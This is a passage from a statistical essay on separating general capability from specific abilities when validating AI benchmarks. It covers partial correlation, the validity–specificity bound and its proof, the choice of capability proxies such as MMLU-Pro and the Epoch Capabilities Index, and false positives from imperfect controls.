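Even with the right formula, a small pool of models can reveal only strong relations. With one proxy, a partial correlation must reach about 0.46 to be significant with 20 models, and about 0.32 with 40. The test also assumes that the models are independent, but models from the same family are not. Thellmann and colleagues check for this by repeating the regression with each of 17 model families left out in turn. They call an effect robust only if, among other conditions, it stays significant every time.

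### Several proxies at once

If capability needs more than one proxy, such as an exam score and a coding score, we predict the target from all of them in a single multiple regression. The formula for specificity stays the same, but *R* is now the correlation between the target and this combined prediction, and *a* is the correlation between the test and the same prediction. In the denominators of the other two coefficients, we replace *a*² with the share of the test's variance that the proxies explain in a separate regression predicting the test score.

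More proxies remove more of general capability, but they can also remove the ability that the test is supposed to measure. *SkillEval* (2026), which estimates how well each language model has mastered a set of skills, shows how far the result can depend on the controls. For 41 skills, it correlates estimated mastery with accuracy on new questions that require the same skill. These are the average partial correlations:

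| Controls | Partial correlation | With questions reassigned to skills at random |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | not given |

The random reassignment keeps every question within its own benchmark, so a correlation of 0.22 remains even when the skill labels mean nothing, probably because the models differ in which benchmarks they are good at. Controlling for the five benchmarks removes this effect and leaves a correlation of 0.135, which seems to reflect the skills. The last row is harder to interpret because either the mastery estimates contain nothing beyond accuracy on the subtasks, or the subtasks are so close to the skills that controlling for them removes the skills too. *SkillEval* reports a substantial overlap between the skills and subtasks, so its estimates can't be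 separated from subtask accuracy.

With few models, extra proxies also fit noise. In a pool of 20 models, five proxies unrelated to the target would still explain about 26% of its variance on average and leave only 13 degrees of freedom. Most studies of AI benchmarks therefore have enough models for only one or two proxies. Those proxies may still measure capability inaccurately, and any capability they miss stays in the residual.

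### Ranks, curves and ceilings

Everything so far assumes that the target rises with the proxy in a straight line. If the relation is curved, capability can remain in the residuals. Suppose that five models have capabilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that the test and target scores both equal the square of capability (1, 4, 9, 16 and 25). Capability determines both scores, so specificity should be zero. But the residuals from the best straight line are +2, −1, −2, −1 and +2 for both scores, which makes the partial correlation 1. Specificity is lower, at 0.19, because the test scores keep their large straight-line component.

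One remedy is to use ranks. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which converts every variable to ranks, fits the regressions to the ranks and correlates the residuals. This is equivalent to putting rank correlations into the formulas above. In the example with squares, all three measures rank the models identically, so no residual variation is left to correlate. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, study whether pairs of models that produce their answers in different ways share fewer mistakes. They control for capability with ranks because its effects may be monotonic but not linear. However, ranks discard the size of the gaps between models, and they help only if the relation never changes direction.

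Another remedy is to fit a curve instead of a line. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) correlated language models' scores on pairs of tests at different points during training, after using a flexible curve to remove the effect of performance on the kind of data the models were being trained on. They found that using a curve instead of a line made little difference. The choice may matter more for other data, and we rarely know the shape of the relationship in advance, so it makes sense to plot the residuals against the proxy and try at least one alternative to a line.

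Ceilings are a common cause of curvature. An exam score can't exceed 100%, while an Arena rating has no upper limit. In Schapiro and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1 scores 84% on MMLU-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 89%, but their creative-writing ratings are 1374 and 1467. This 93-point gap may partly reflect writing ability and partly reflect differences in general capability that MMLU-Pro no longer detects among strong models. Using ranks doesn't solve this problem, because when models score close together near the top of an exam, a few lucky answers can decide their order.

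A partial correlation can't be calculated when all of a model's scores are at the ceiling. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) compares how well models answer questions with how well they judge other models' answers to the same questions, using questions rather than models as data points. Mistral Medium 3 answered every question in a set of mathematics problems correctly, and the study lists its partial correlation as 0. The correlation is actually undefined because the model's answer scores did not vary, so the zero is not evidence that answering and judging are unrelated.

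### When specificity exceeds validity

Removing capability usually lowers a correlation, but it can also raise it, which statisticians call suppression. In the simplest case, the test has no correlation with the proxy (*a* = 0). The formula then becomes *s* = *v* / √(1 − *R*²), which is always larger than *v* if the target depends on capability. If *R* is 0.87, a validity of 0.40 gives a specificity of 0.81.

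Most of the target's variance came from capability, and this test could not predict that part. Removing it makes the test's contribution a larger share of the variance that is left, but doesn't make the test a better predictor than its validity indicated. The test adds 0.16 to *R*², the same amount it explains on its own.

If the test correlates negatively with capability, removing capability reveals a stronger relation between the test and the target. Suppose *v* is 0.30, *R* is 0.50 and *a* is −0.20. Stronger models tend to do better on the target but slightly worse on the test, which masks part of that relation. Specificity is 0.46, and the gain in *R*² is 0.17, almost twice the 0.09 that the test explains on its own.

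For positive *v* and *R*, specificity exceeds validity when *a* is smaller than *v*(1 − √(1 − *R*²))/*R*. In the worked example, PACE's correlation with capability would have to be below about 0.43 for this to happen, but we assumed it was 0.66.

The clearest apparent case in Schapiro and colleagues' results is the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. Its target is Mazur Creative Writing, a benchmark in which language models grade short stories that must include certain elements. The validity is 0.61 and the specificity is 0.68. Mazur's correlation with MMLU-Pro is only 0.47, so the formula implies that the word test is almost uncorrelated with capability (about 0.02). The same calculation with Arena's creative-writing rating as the target implies that the word test's correlation with capability is about 0.34.

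The two implied values probably differ because the validity for Mazur comes from 21 models and the specificity from fewer. The rise from 0.61 to 0.68 is also small compared with the uncertainty, since a correlation of 0.61 over 21 models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.82.

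## The limit on having both validity and specificity

Specificity can be higher than validity, but they can't both be perfect unless the target has no correlation with the capability proxy. A test with a validity of 1 has the same scores as the target apart from a change of scale, so it reflects capability exactly as much as the target does. Schapiro and colleagues prove a general version of this limit, which they call the validity–specificity frontier. For a test with validity *v* and a target with capability loading *R*,

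|*s*| ≤ *v*√(1 − *R*²) + |*R*|√(1 − *v*²)

The right-hand side is the ceiling on specificity. Schapiro and colleagues state the theorem for any test, but it requires *v* to be at least 0. At *v* = −1 the right-hand side is negative, and |*s*| can't be negative. For tests that correlate negatively with the target, the formula works if we replace *v* with its absolute value.

The absolute-value bars around *R* matter less, because a least-squares prediction never correlates negatively with the scores it predicts. Schapiro and colleagues give *R* as about −0.32 for NoveltyBench, which measures how varied a model's answers are, but this is the benchmark's correlation with MMLU-Pro itself rather than with a prediction. The negative sign doesn't affect the ceiling, which depends only on the size of *R*.

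### Proof

Specificity is (*v* − *aR*) / √(1 − *R*²), where *a* is the correlation between the test and the target's prediction from the proxy. For given *v* and *R*, specificity is highest when *a* is lowest. To prove the limit, we therefore need to find the lowest possible value of *a*.

We start with the matrix of the three correlations:

| | Test | Target | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test** | 1 | *v* | *a* |
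| **Target** | *v* | 1 | *R* |
| **Prediction** | *a* | *R* | 1 |

Every correlation matrix is positive semi-definite, which means that no weighted sum of the standardised scores has a negative variance. The determinant of the matrix therefore can't be negative:

1 + 2*vaR* − *v*² − *a*² − *R*² ≥ 0

Rearranging gives

(*a* − *vR*)² ≤ (1 − *v*²)(1 − *R*²)

so *a* can differ from *vR* by at most √((1 − *v*²)(1 − *R*²)). Substituting the lowest possible *a* into the numerator of the specificity formula gives *v*(1 − *R*²) + *R*√((1 − *v*²)(1 − *R*²)). Dividing by √(1 − *R*²) then gives the ceiling, *v*√(1 − *R*²) + *R*√(1 − *v*²).

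In the same way, the highest possible *a* gives a lower bound on *s* of *v*√(1 − *R*²) − *R*√(1 − *v*²). With *v* and *R* both non-negative, the lower bound is never further from zero than the upper bound, so the upper bound also holds for |*s*|.

Yule (1927), in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, derives the interval for *a* from the fact that a partial correlation must lie between −1 and 1. The partial correlation reaches one of these limits at each end of the interval. The forum post *when is correlation transitive* gives another short proof and constructs variables that reach both ends, so no tighter bound is possible from *v* and *R* alone.

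The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, and it works for several proxies as well as one. But it requires all the correlations to come from the same models. Schapiro and colleagues' validities and *R* come from different sets of models, so a published result could slightly exceed the ceiling without contradicting the theorem.

### The ceiling as an angle

We can picture each set of standardised scores as an arrow, with one coordinate per model. The correlation between two sets of scores is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

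Let α be the angle between the test and the target, so that *v* = cos α, and let β be the angle between the target and its prediction from capability, so that *R* = cos β. The angle between the test and the prediction is at most α + β, and it reaches that maximum only if all three arrows lie in one plane, with the target between the other two. The lowest possible *a* is therefore cos(α + β), and the highest is cos(α − β). Castano, Paksoy and Zhang (2014) write the ends of the interval in this form in *Angles, triangle inequalities, correlation matrices and metric-preserving and subadditive functions*.

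The residual's arrow lies in the plane of the prediction and the target, at right angles to the prediction. If the test makes an angle of α + β with the prediction, its correlation with the residual is sin(α + β). This is the theorem's ceiling, because sin(α + β) = cos α sin β + cos β sin α.

For Arena's creative-writing rating, *R* is 0.87 and β is about 29.5°. A perfectly valid test points in the same direction as the target, so its specificity is sin 29.5°, or 0.49. As we turn the test away from the target and further from capability, its validity falls but its specificity rises. At α = 60.5°, the test is at right angles to capability and its specificity is 1. Beyond that, the test correlates negatively with capability and its specificity falls again.

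### What the bound allows when *R* is 0.87

Schapiro and colleagues give the cap of 0.49 for a perfectly valid test. The other numbers below are not in their paper, but follow from the formula:

| Validity | Lowest possible specificity | Highest possible specificity | Test's correlation with capability at the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.87 | 0.87 | −0.49 |
| 0.49 | −0.52 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.71 | −0.26 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
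| 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The upper bound on specificity is severe only when validity is nearly perfect. Lowering validity from 1 to 0.95 raises the bound from 0.49 to 0.74. At PACE's validity of 0.71, the bound is 0.96, more than twice PACE's specificity of 0.41. So the theorem doesn't explain why a moderately valid test has low specificity.

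The table also shows that the trade-off arises because a test with a validity above 0.49 must correlate positively with capability. At a validity of 0.71 that correlation must be at least 0.27, and at 0.95 at least 0.67. We can draw such conclusions only because *R* is so high. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that two equal correlations must be at least 0.707 before we can infer even the sign of the third.

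A test can do well on both criteria at once. Validity equals the ceiling when α is half of 90° − β, which gives

*v* = *s* = √((1 + √(1 − *R*²)) / 2)

With *R* at 0.87, *v* and *s* are both 0.86. Their sum is also largest at this point, which Schapiro and colleagues mark on their plot of the ceiling for each kind of creative work. In standardised units, the score on a test that reached this point would equal 1.75 times the target minus 1.02 times the capability prediction. The test would reward models for writing well and penalise them for being capable, yet its scores would still correlate with capability at 0.50. A word test that behaves like this is mathematically possible but hard to imagine.

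A validity greater than |*R*| guarantees positive specificity. Specificity is then at least sin(β − α), which is positive when the test is closer to the target than capability is. A test that predicts the target better than the capability proxy does must therefore contain information about the target that the proxy lacks.

This guarantee is of little practical use for a target as closely tied to general capability as Arena's creative-writing rating, because it requires a validity above 0.87. For Mazur Creative Writing, where *R* is 0.47, a validity of 0.5 would be enough. However, the guarantee covers only the models in the pool, and with 20 models a test could pass the threshold by luck.

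### Why a perfect test gets only 0.49

The cap of 0.49 does not reflect a flaw in the test, because even a perfect measure of the target would score 0.49. Suppose we use Arena's creative-writing rating as a test of itself. Its validity is 1, and its specificity is the correlation between the full rating and its residual. The residual has 24% of the rating's variance, so the correlation is √0.24, or 0.49.

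The partial correlation in this example is 1, because removing capability from both variables leaves identical residuals. A test can have a partial correlation of 1 with the target at any validity, since the partial correlation always reaches 1 where specificity reaches its ceiling. The limit therefore doesn't affect studies that remove the control from both variables, such as Boglioni and colleagues' comparison of generalisation tests or the skill estimates in *SkillEval*.

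High validity also guarantees a much higher minimum for partial correlation than for specificity. If *v* is greater than *R*, the partial correlation is at least √((*v*² − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²)). With *R* at 0.87 and *v* at 0.95, this minimum is 0.77, while specificity could be as low as 0.20. Both coefficients show that the test measures something beyond capability, but anyone who saw only the specificity of 0.20 might dismiss an excellent test.

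Accounting researchers have met a similar problem. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018), in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, examine a common two-step procedure that regresses an outcome on some variables and then uses the residuals as the outcome in a second regression. They show that the usual version gives biased coefficients and standard errors. *On the Use of Residuals as Dependent Variables* (2022) warns that using residuals this way can produce both false positives and false negatives.

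The bias is easy to see when the target serves as its own test. A single regression of the target on both the test and the proxy gives the test a coefficient of 1, while regressing the target's residual on the test gives 0.24. With one test and the same proxy throughout, the two-step coefficient is always the single-regression coefficient multiplied by 1 − *a*², so the bias can make a relation look weaker but can't reverse its sign.

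Schapiro and colleagues use specificity as a correlation, not as an estimate of a regression coefficient, so this is not an error in their calculation. But specificity penalises a test for reflecting capability even when the target reflects it just as much.

### A more useful comparison than the ceiling

Because the ceiling is so high for moderately valid tests, it helps to have a second standard, such as a noisy copy of the target (the target's scores plus random error). This copy correlates with capability only because the target does, so *a* = *vR*. The formula then gives a specificity of *v*√(1 − *R*²), exactly halfway between the floor and the ceiling.

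A noisy copy of Arena's creative-writing rating with a validity of 0.71 would have a specificity of 0.35. PACE's specificity of 0.41 is slightly higher, so it is about what we would expect from an imprecise measure of the rating itself. This doesn't show that PACE is such a measure, because very different tests can have the same two correlations. PACE's specificity would look poor compared with the ceiling of 0.96.

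*when is correlation transitive* derives the product *vR* differently, as the average value of *a* for a given *v* and *R* if the arrows point in random directions. According to the discussion below the post, the product is a sensible estimate only when we know nothing else about the variables. For AI benchmarks, we also know that general capability raises most scores, so a typical test may have a higher *a* and a lower specificity than the noisy copy.

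The comparison also shows why specificities for different targets are not on the same scale. A noisy copy of Mazur Creative Writing with a validity of 0.71 would have a specificity of 0.63, while a noisy copy of Arena with the same validity would have a specificity of 0.35. The two copies would measure their targets equally well, and their specificities would differ only because the targets have different capability loadings.

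### Targets that capability predicts almost perfectly

Schapiro and colleagues conclude that a target with |*R*| near 1 leaves "almost no specificity headroom" for any test, but their formula supports this only for tests with near-perfect validity. If *R* is 0.99, a perfectly valid test has a specificity of 0.14, but another test could reach 0.76 on both validity and specificity. As *R* approaches 1, the highest value a test can reach on both falls only to about 0.71.

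Their conclusion may still be right in practice, because every target contains some measurement error, such as chance variation in which people vote on Arena. A test can't predict this error except by luck. When *R* is 0.99, the residual contains only 2% of the target's variance. If random error accounts for 1.5% of the variance, three-quarters of the residual is unpredictable and specificity can't exceed about 0.50, whatever the test's validity.

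The same reasoning applies to less extreme targets. If random error made up 10% of the variance in Arena's creative-writing ratings, the highest possible specificity would be about 0.77, much lower than the theorem's limit of 0.96 for a test with PACE's validity.

A high ceiling doesn't make a benchmark good, either. LiveIdeaBench has the lowest capability loading of the seven targets in Schapiro and colleagues' study, at 0.18, so even a perfectly valid test of it could have a specificity of 0.98. But a benchmark that gave models random scores would have an equally high ceiling, and so would a good benchmark paired with a poor measure of capability.

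## Choosing and measuring the capability to be removed

A capability proxy can distort specificity in either direction. If it misses part of general capability, the missed part stays in the residual, and a test that measures nothing else can appear specific. If it includes some of the ability that the test should measure, the regression removes that ability too, and a good test can appear worthless. These are the usual choices:

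| Proxy | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters, or training compute | Differences due to the scale of training | Misses better data and methods, and most companies keep the figures secret |
| Release date | The general improvement of models over time | Misses differences between models of the same age |
| One exam, such as MMLU-Pro | Whatever helps with exam questions, mostly knowledge and reasoning | Separates models poorly near the maximum score |
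| First principal component of several benchmarks | Whatever those benchmarks have most in common | Needs a score for every model on every benchmark |
| Stitched index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index | Much the same, for models that took different benchmarks | May contain the target benchmark |

Model size, compute and release date are proxies for general capability that developers choose without reference to the model's scores. These proxies can't contain the ability under study, but they miss much of general capability. Exam scores, components and indices capture more of it, but they depend on everything that helps a model answer questions, which may include the ability under study.

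### Size, compute and release date

Kearns measured how far model size explains the correlation between benchmarks. He used the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BBH, which range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. For each subtask, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from the logarithm of the number of parameters, and then correlated the residuals between subtasks. Controlling for size this way reduced the mean rank correlation by a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.48.

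The one-factor model gives a rough estimate of how well size serves as a proxy for *G*. If size affects the scores only through *G*, a fall from 0.64 to 0.48 implies that size loads at about 0.7 on *G* and explains a little under half of its variance. Other estimates are similar or lower. Size explains 47% of the variance of the dominant factor in Kearns's own data, and Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variance in leaderboard scores to size. Ilić and Gignac's correlation of 0.54 corresponds to 29%.

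Kearns's results don't quite support his view that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 subtasks, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. When he transformed the scores to straighten out the S-shape, without using size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size barely changed these figures (to 41%, 36% and 14%), so the transformation broke up the dominant factor with little contribution from size.

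Size is also a poor guide across generations of models. The *MMLU Pro* results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists 84% for a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 and 81% for the older Qwen 3 with 235 billion parameters. Training compute is somewhat better because it also reflects the amount of training data. But training methods improve, so the same compute produces a more capable model each year.

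Release date is available for nearly every model and has almost no measurement error, but models of the same age can differ greatly in capability. GPT 5.4 scores 87% on MMLU-Pro, while GPT 5.4 Nano, a small model of the same generation, scores 77%. Release date works best in a pool that contains only the leading models of each period.

### How well MMLU-Pro separates models in 2026

Schapiro and colleagues used MMLU-Pro as their only proxy. MMLU-Pro still separates weak models from strong ones, but the strong models' scores are now close together. Of the 138 models Vals AI lists, the weaker half score between 30% and 84%, and the stronger half between 84% and 92%. The top 20 are within about four points of each other. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models.

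*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it no longer reliably distinguishes the top models and their scores approach the highest level observed. Its saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the error, and close to 0 when the gap is relatively large. The paper finds saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks studied.

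Akhtar and colleagues' formula, applied to Vals AI's scores, gives MMLU-Pro an index of 0.72, which counts as high. But this result depends on replacing the number of questions with its square root, which they do to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis. This treats MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions as if there were about 110. With all 12,000 counted, the index is practically zero, because a gap of 0.8 points between two models scoring near 90% is already more than chance would usually produce.

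MMLU-Pro can still distinguish between leading models by exam skill, but the remaining differences may not reflect general capability. Claude Opus 4 without extended thinking scores 86.2%, slightly more than o3 at 85.6%. But on a broader index described below, o3 is well ahead of Claude Opus 4, even when Claude uses extended thinking. Near the top of an exam, a model's rank may depend on a few obscure subjects or on questions with disputed answers.

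The index also shows how much the exam compresses differences among the strongest models. From GPT-4o to o1, the index rises by 0.51 units and the MMLU-Pro score by about nine points. From o1 to GPT-5, the index rises by 0.37 units and the MMLU-Pro score by only three points. The comparison is rough because the two sources may have run the models with different settings, but it suggests that a point on MMLU-Pro represents about twice as much capability between o1 and GPT-5 as between GPT-4o and o1.

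This is a moderate problem for a pool like Schapiro and colleagues', where scores range from 22% to 89%. In a study of only leading models, MMLU-Pro would leave much of their difference in capability in the residual. Switching to a harder exam may help only for a while. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, removed MMLU-Pro from version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index. In September 2026, the company also dropped GPQA Diamond, an obvious replacement, because it too had become saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

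### Components and stitched indices

A first principal component combines scores from several benchmarks, so the peculiarities of any one matter less. Ren and colleagues built one for their study of safety benchmarks. But the calculation needs a complete table of scores, and few models have been tested on every benchmark. Before Epoch AI calculated a component for its own collection, it estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The component captured about half of the variance. Its weights on the 12 most important benchmarks were all between 0.19 and 0.30, so it was fairly close to a plain average.

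Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid the need for a complete table by fitting a curve to the scores that exist. For model *m* and benchmark *b*, they assume that

score = σ(α*ᵦ*(*Cₘ* − *Dᵦ*))

where *Cₘ* is the model's capability, *Dᵦ* is the benchmark's difficulty and α*ᵦ* determines how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared, because other models took both models' benchmarks and so link the scales.

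Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores in a complete table. The result is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, but for benchmarks with more than 40 scores it explains 81% of the variance on average. Some errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench.

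As a check, they used the index to predict METR's time horizons, fitting the relation on about 60% of the models and testing it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond explained 75%, and the median over 18 individual benchmarks was 62%. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, explained 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

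The index has changed since then. It now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version that also estimates the uncertainty of each value. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their field, and that developers can raise a model's value by optimising for well-known benchmarks. A model's value can also change when data are added for other models, so a study that controls for the ECI should record which version it used.

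It is hard to know how closely such an index tracks *G*, but comparing two indices gives some indication. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95, over 118 model versions, between the ECI and an index built from a different set of benchmarks. If both indices measure *G* equally well and have unrelated errors, each has a loading on *G* of √0.95, or about 0.97. This estimate is probably too high, because two indices that both give coding a lot of weight, for example, would agree partly for that reason.

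### When the proxy contains the ability

A broad index is more likely than a single exam to contain the target itself. Epoch AI's ECI includes Lech Mazur's writing benchmark, which is one of Schapiro and colleagues' targets for creative writing. The ECI also includes METR's time horizons, so repeating Ho and colleagues' check with the current index would no longer give an independent result.

Including the target benchmark in the capability index can matter even with 59 benchmarks, because each model has scores on only some of them, about seven on average in Ho and colleagues' data. Suppose that seven benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.5. The target then correlates at 0.65 with the average of the other six, but at 0.76 with the average of all seven. For a noisy copy of the target with a validity of 0.71, including the target in the index lowers specificity from 0.54 to 0.46. The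 solution is to recalculate the index without the target, as *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding* did when it controlled for each model's mean score on the remaining tasks.

Removing the target isn't enough if other benchmarks in the index measure the same ability. Take the earlier example of a test with loadings of 0.6 on *G* and 0.5 on a specific ability *S*, and a target with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6. Their correlation is 0.72, of which 0.30 comes from *S*. Specificity depends on the proxy as follows:

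| Proxy's loading on *G* | Proxy's loading on *S* | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

Even a modest loading on *S* nearly halves the specificity, although the test and the target are unchanged. This is over-control, which means removing part of what one hoped to find.

How much an index over-controls therefore depends on the ability being tested. The ECI contains SWE-bench Verified, Aider Polyglot and other coding benchmarks, so controlling for it would remove some coding ability from a coding target. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that its benchmarks include almost nothing on cybersecurity. A hacking test and a coding test of equal quality could get different specificities just because Epoch AI has collected more coding benchmarks.

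### Capability as a confounder or a cause

Even a proxy that measures only *G* can remove too much, depending on why capability and the ability are correlated. General capability might help a model follow PACE's instructions and, separately, help it write a coherent story. It would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes the two scores correlate even if word associations have nothing to do with writing, so removing it would be right.

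But general capability might instead make a model better at forming remote associations, which then improve both its word chains and its stories. In that case PACE measures what it should, and regressing capability out of the target discards whatever part of the model's associative ability comes from general capability.

Controlling for size has the same problem. Kearns treats size as an upstream cause of capabilities, although he cautions that his model doesn't allow causal inference. If larger models write better because they are larger, controlling for size removes a real difference in how well they write.

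Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce the same dominant component. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks, and developers can improve only that ability. A test of creativity would then have no separate creative ability to detect, and low specificity would be the correct result. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one. The dominant component would then partly reflect how much developers can invest, and removing it from coding benchmark scores would also remove genuine coding ability.

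The second component in Epoch AI's data is weak evidence for the contingent world. Claude models score high on it because they are good at tasks that require acting on a computer, but not as good at vision or advanced mathematics. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. However, the component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't consider the evidence strong.

### When the proxy misses part of capability

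Now suppose that the test, the target and the proxy have loadings of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 on *G* and nothing else in common. The test measures only general capability, so its specificity should be zero. Validity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, the test's correlation with the proxy is also 0.72, and *R* is 0.81. The formula gives

*s* = (0.72 − 0.72 × 0.81) / √(1 − 0.81²) = 0.23

The test appears to have some specificity because the proxy removes only part of *G*. If the proxy's loading is *z*, the numerator equals *v*(1 − *z*²), so the share of the correlation that remains is the share of the proxy's variance that doesn't come from *G*. This share is 19% with a loading of 0.9. With a loading of 0.97, it is 6%, and specificity falls to about 0.09. With a loading of 0.7, roughly that of model size, specificity would be 0.47, higher than PACE's 0.41.

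With Schapiro and colleagues' significance test, a specificity of 0.23 isn't significant with 40 models (*p* = 0.15) but is significant with 100 (*p* = 0.02). With the standard formula, it is significant with 40 (*p* = 0.04). Testing more models makes the wrong conclusion more likely, because more models give a more precise estimate of the false specificity.

The same numbers can also arise when the test does measure something other than general capability. Suppose that the proxy measures *G* perfectly, and that the test and target both depend on a distinct ability that correlates with *G* at 0.9. If their loadings on that ability are 0.8 and 0.9 respectively, the three correlations are again 0.72, 0.72 and 0.81, and specificity is again 0.23. We can't tell the two cases apart by any calculation from these three sets of scores, so we need separate evidence about how well the proxy measures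 *G*.

### False positives in large samples

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, studied how often this problem misleads researchers. They illustrate it with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Both rise on hot days, so they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, as it should. But controlling only for people's ratings of how hot it felt leaves a highly significant partial correlation of 0.33. The false relation appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

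The ratings in this example had a reliability of 0.40. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that comes from the thing it is meant to measure, so in the one-factor model it is the square of the loading. Westfall and Yarkoni then derived the false-positive rate for other combinations of sample size, correlation and reliability. In each case the control fully explains the relation, and an accurate test would go wrong 5% of the time. These are some of their results:

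| Sample size | Correlation of the control with predictor and outcome | False positives at reliability 0.4 | False positives at reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The rate rises down the table even though the correlations get weaker. If the correlations stayed constant, it would rise faster and approach 100%. Improving reliability doesn't always lower the rate, which is usually highest when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7, because very unreliable measures rarely produce significant results of any kind.

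Pools of AI models are small, which might seem reassuring, but their scores depend on general capability much more strongly than most psychological measures depend on their confounders. For the worthless test above, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 for the test and target, a standard approximation gives these false-positive rates:

| Proxy's loading on *G* | False specificity | 20 models | 40 models | 100 models |
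|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 74% | 97% | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 29% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.97 | 0.09 | 9% | 13% | 28% |

These rates are for the standard significance test. Schapiro and colleagues' more conservative formula would give lower rates but the same false specificity. A loading of 0.9 corresponds to a reliability of 0.81, which psychologists would normally consider acceptable, but here, with a pool of 40 models, it is about as good as tossing a coin.

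Abandoning significance tests doesn't solve the problem. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, the true partial correlation is 0.01, but with 100 observations and a reliability of 0.4, the average estimate is 0.22. Ninety-five percent of the estimates lie between 0.02 and 0.40, so most studies would overestimate a correlation that is close to zero.

They also warn against concluding that two measures are distinct because each predicts an outcome after controlling for the other. Two noisy measures of the same thing will often do this. With reliabilities of 0.8, 300 observations and a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, it happens more than 65% of the time. So if MMLU-Pro and a word test both help predict creative writing, they may just be two noisy measures of general capability.

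### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to control for several proxies at once. If one proxy with a loading of 0.9 leaves a false specificity of 0.23, two such proxies reduce it to 0.14 and three to 0.10, assuming their errors are unrelated. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, for instance, both test scientific knowledge, so using them together would reduce false specificity by less than this. Adding proxies also increases the risk of over-control.

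Repeating an analysis with one proxy at a time gives limited support for specificity. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, repeated its analysis with Arena ratings and Artificial Analysis's index in place of the ECI, and the two results it checked kept the same signs. This is good evidence that a result doesn't depend on the quirks of one scale. But all three proxies are imperfect, so they could all fail to remove some of the capability and err in the same direction.

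A second approach is to correct for unreliability. If we know the proxy's loading, *z*, we can divide both of the proxy's correlations by it before using the formula. In the example, 0.72 becomes 0.80 and 0.81 becomes 0.90, so the numerator is 0.72 − 0.80 × 0.90 = 0, which is the correct value. The correction assumes that whatever else the proxy measures is uncorrelated with the test and the target.

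The difficulty is finding *z*. Psychologists often estimate reliability by comparing scores on two halves of a test. MMLU-Pro has 12,000 questions, so its two halves would agree almost perfectly in a wide pool, and the correction would change almost nothing. This agreement would show that MMLU-Pro measures something precisely, but not that it measures *G* rather than, say, academic knowledge. A correlation with very different measures of capability is more informative, though it also depends on the pool.

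Latent-variable models extend factor analysis by simultaneously estimating the loadings on an unobserved ability and the relation of interest. Westfall and Yarkoni demonstrate this with data from 604 adults who completed two personality questionnaires with overlapping traits. The two extraversion measures often appeared to contribute separately to predicting behaviour in ordinary regressions, but almost never did in the latent-variable models, which fits the theory that both measure the same trait.

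Hardy and colleagues found a similar benefit with AI models. Using the Open LLM Leaderboard, they estimated how consistent the relation between model size and performance was across contributors, architectures and other groupings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the relation's reliability was 0.53 when they measured performance by raw scores and 0.97 when they used the latent general factor.

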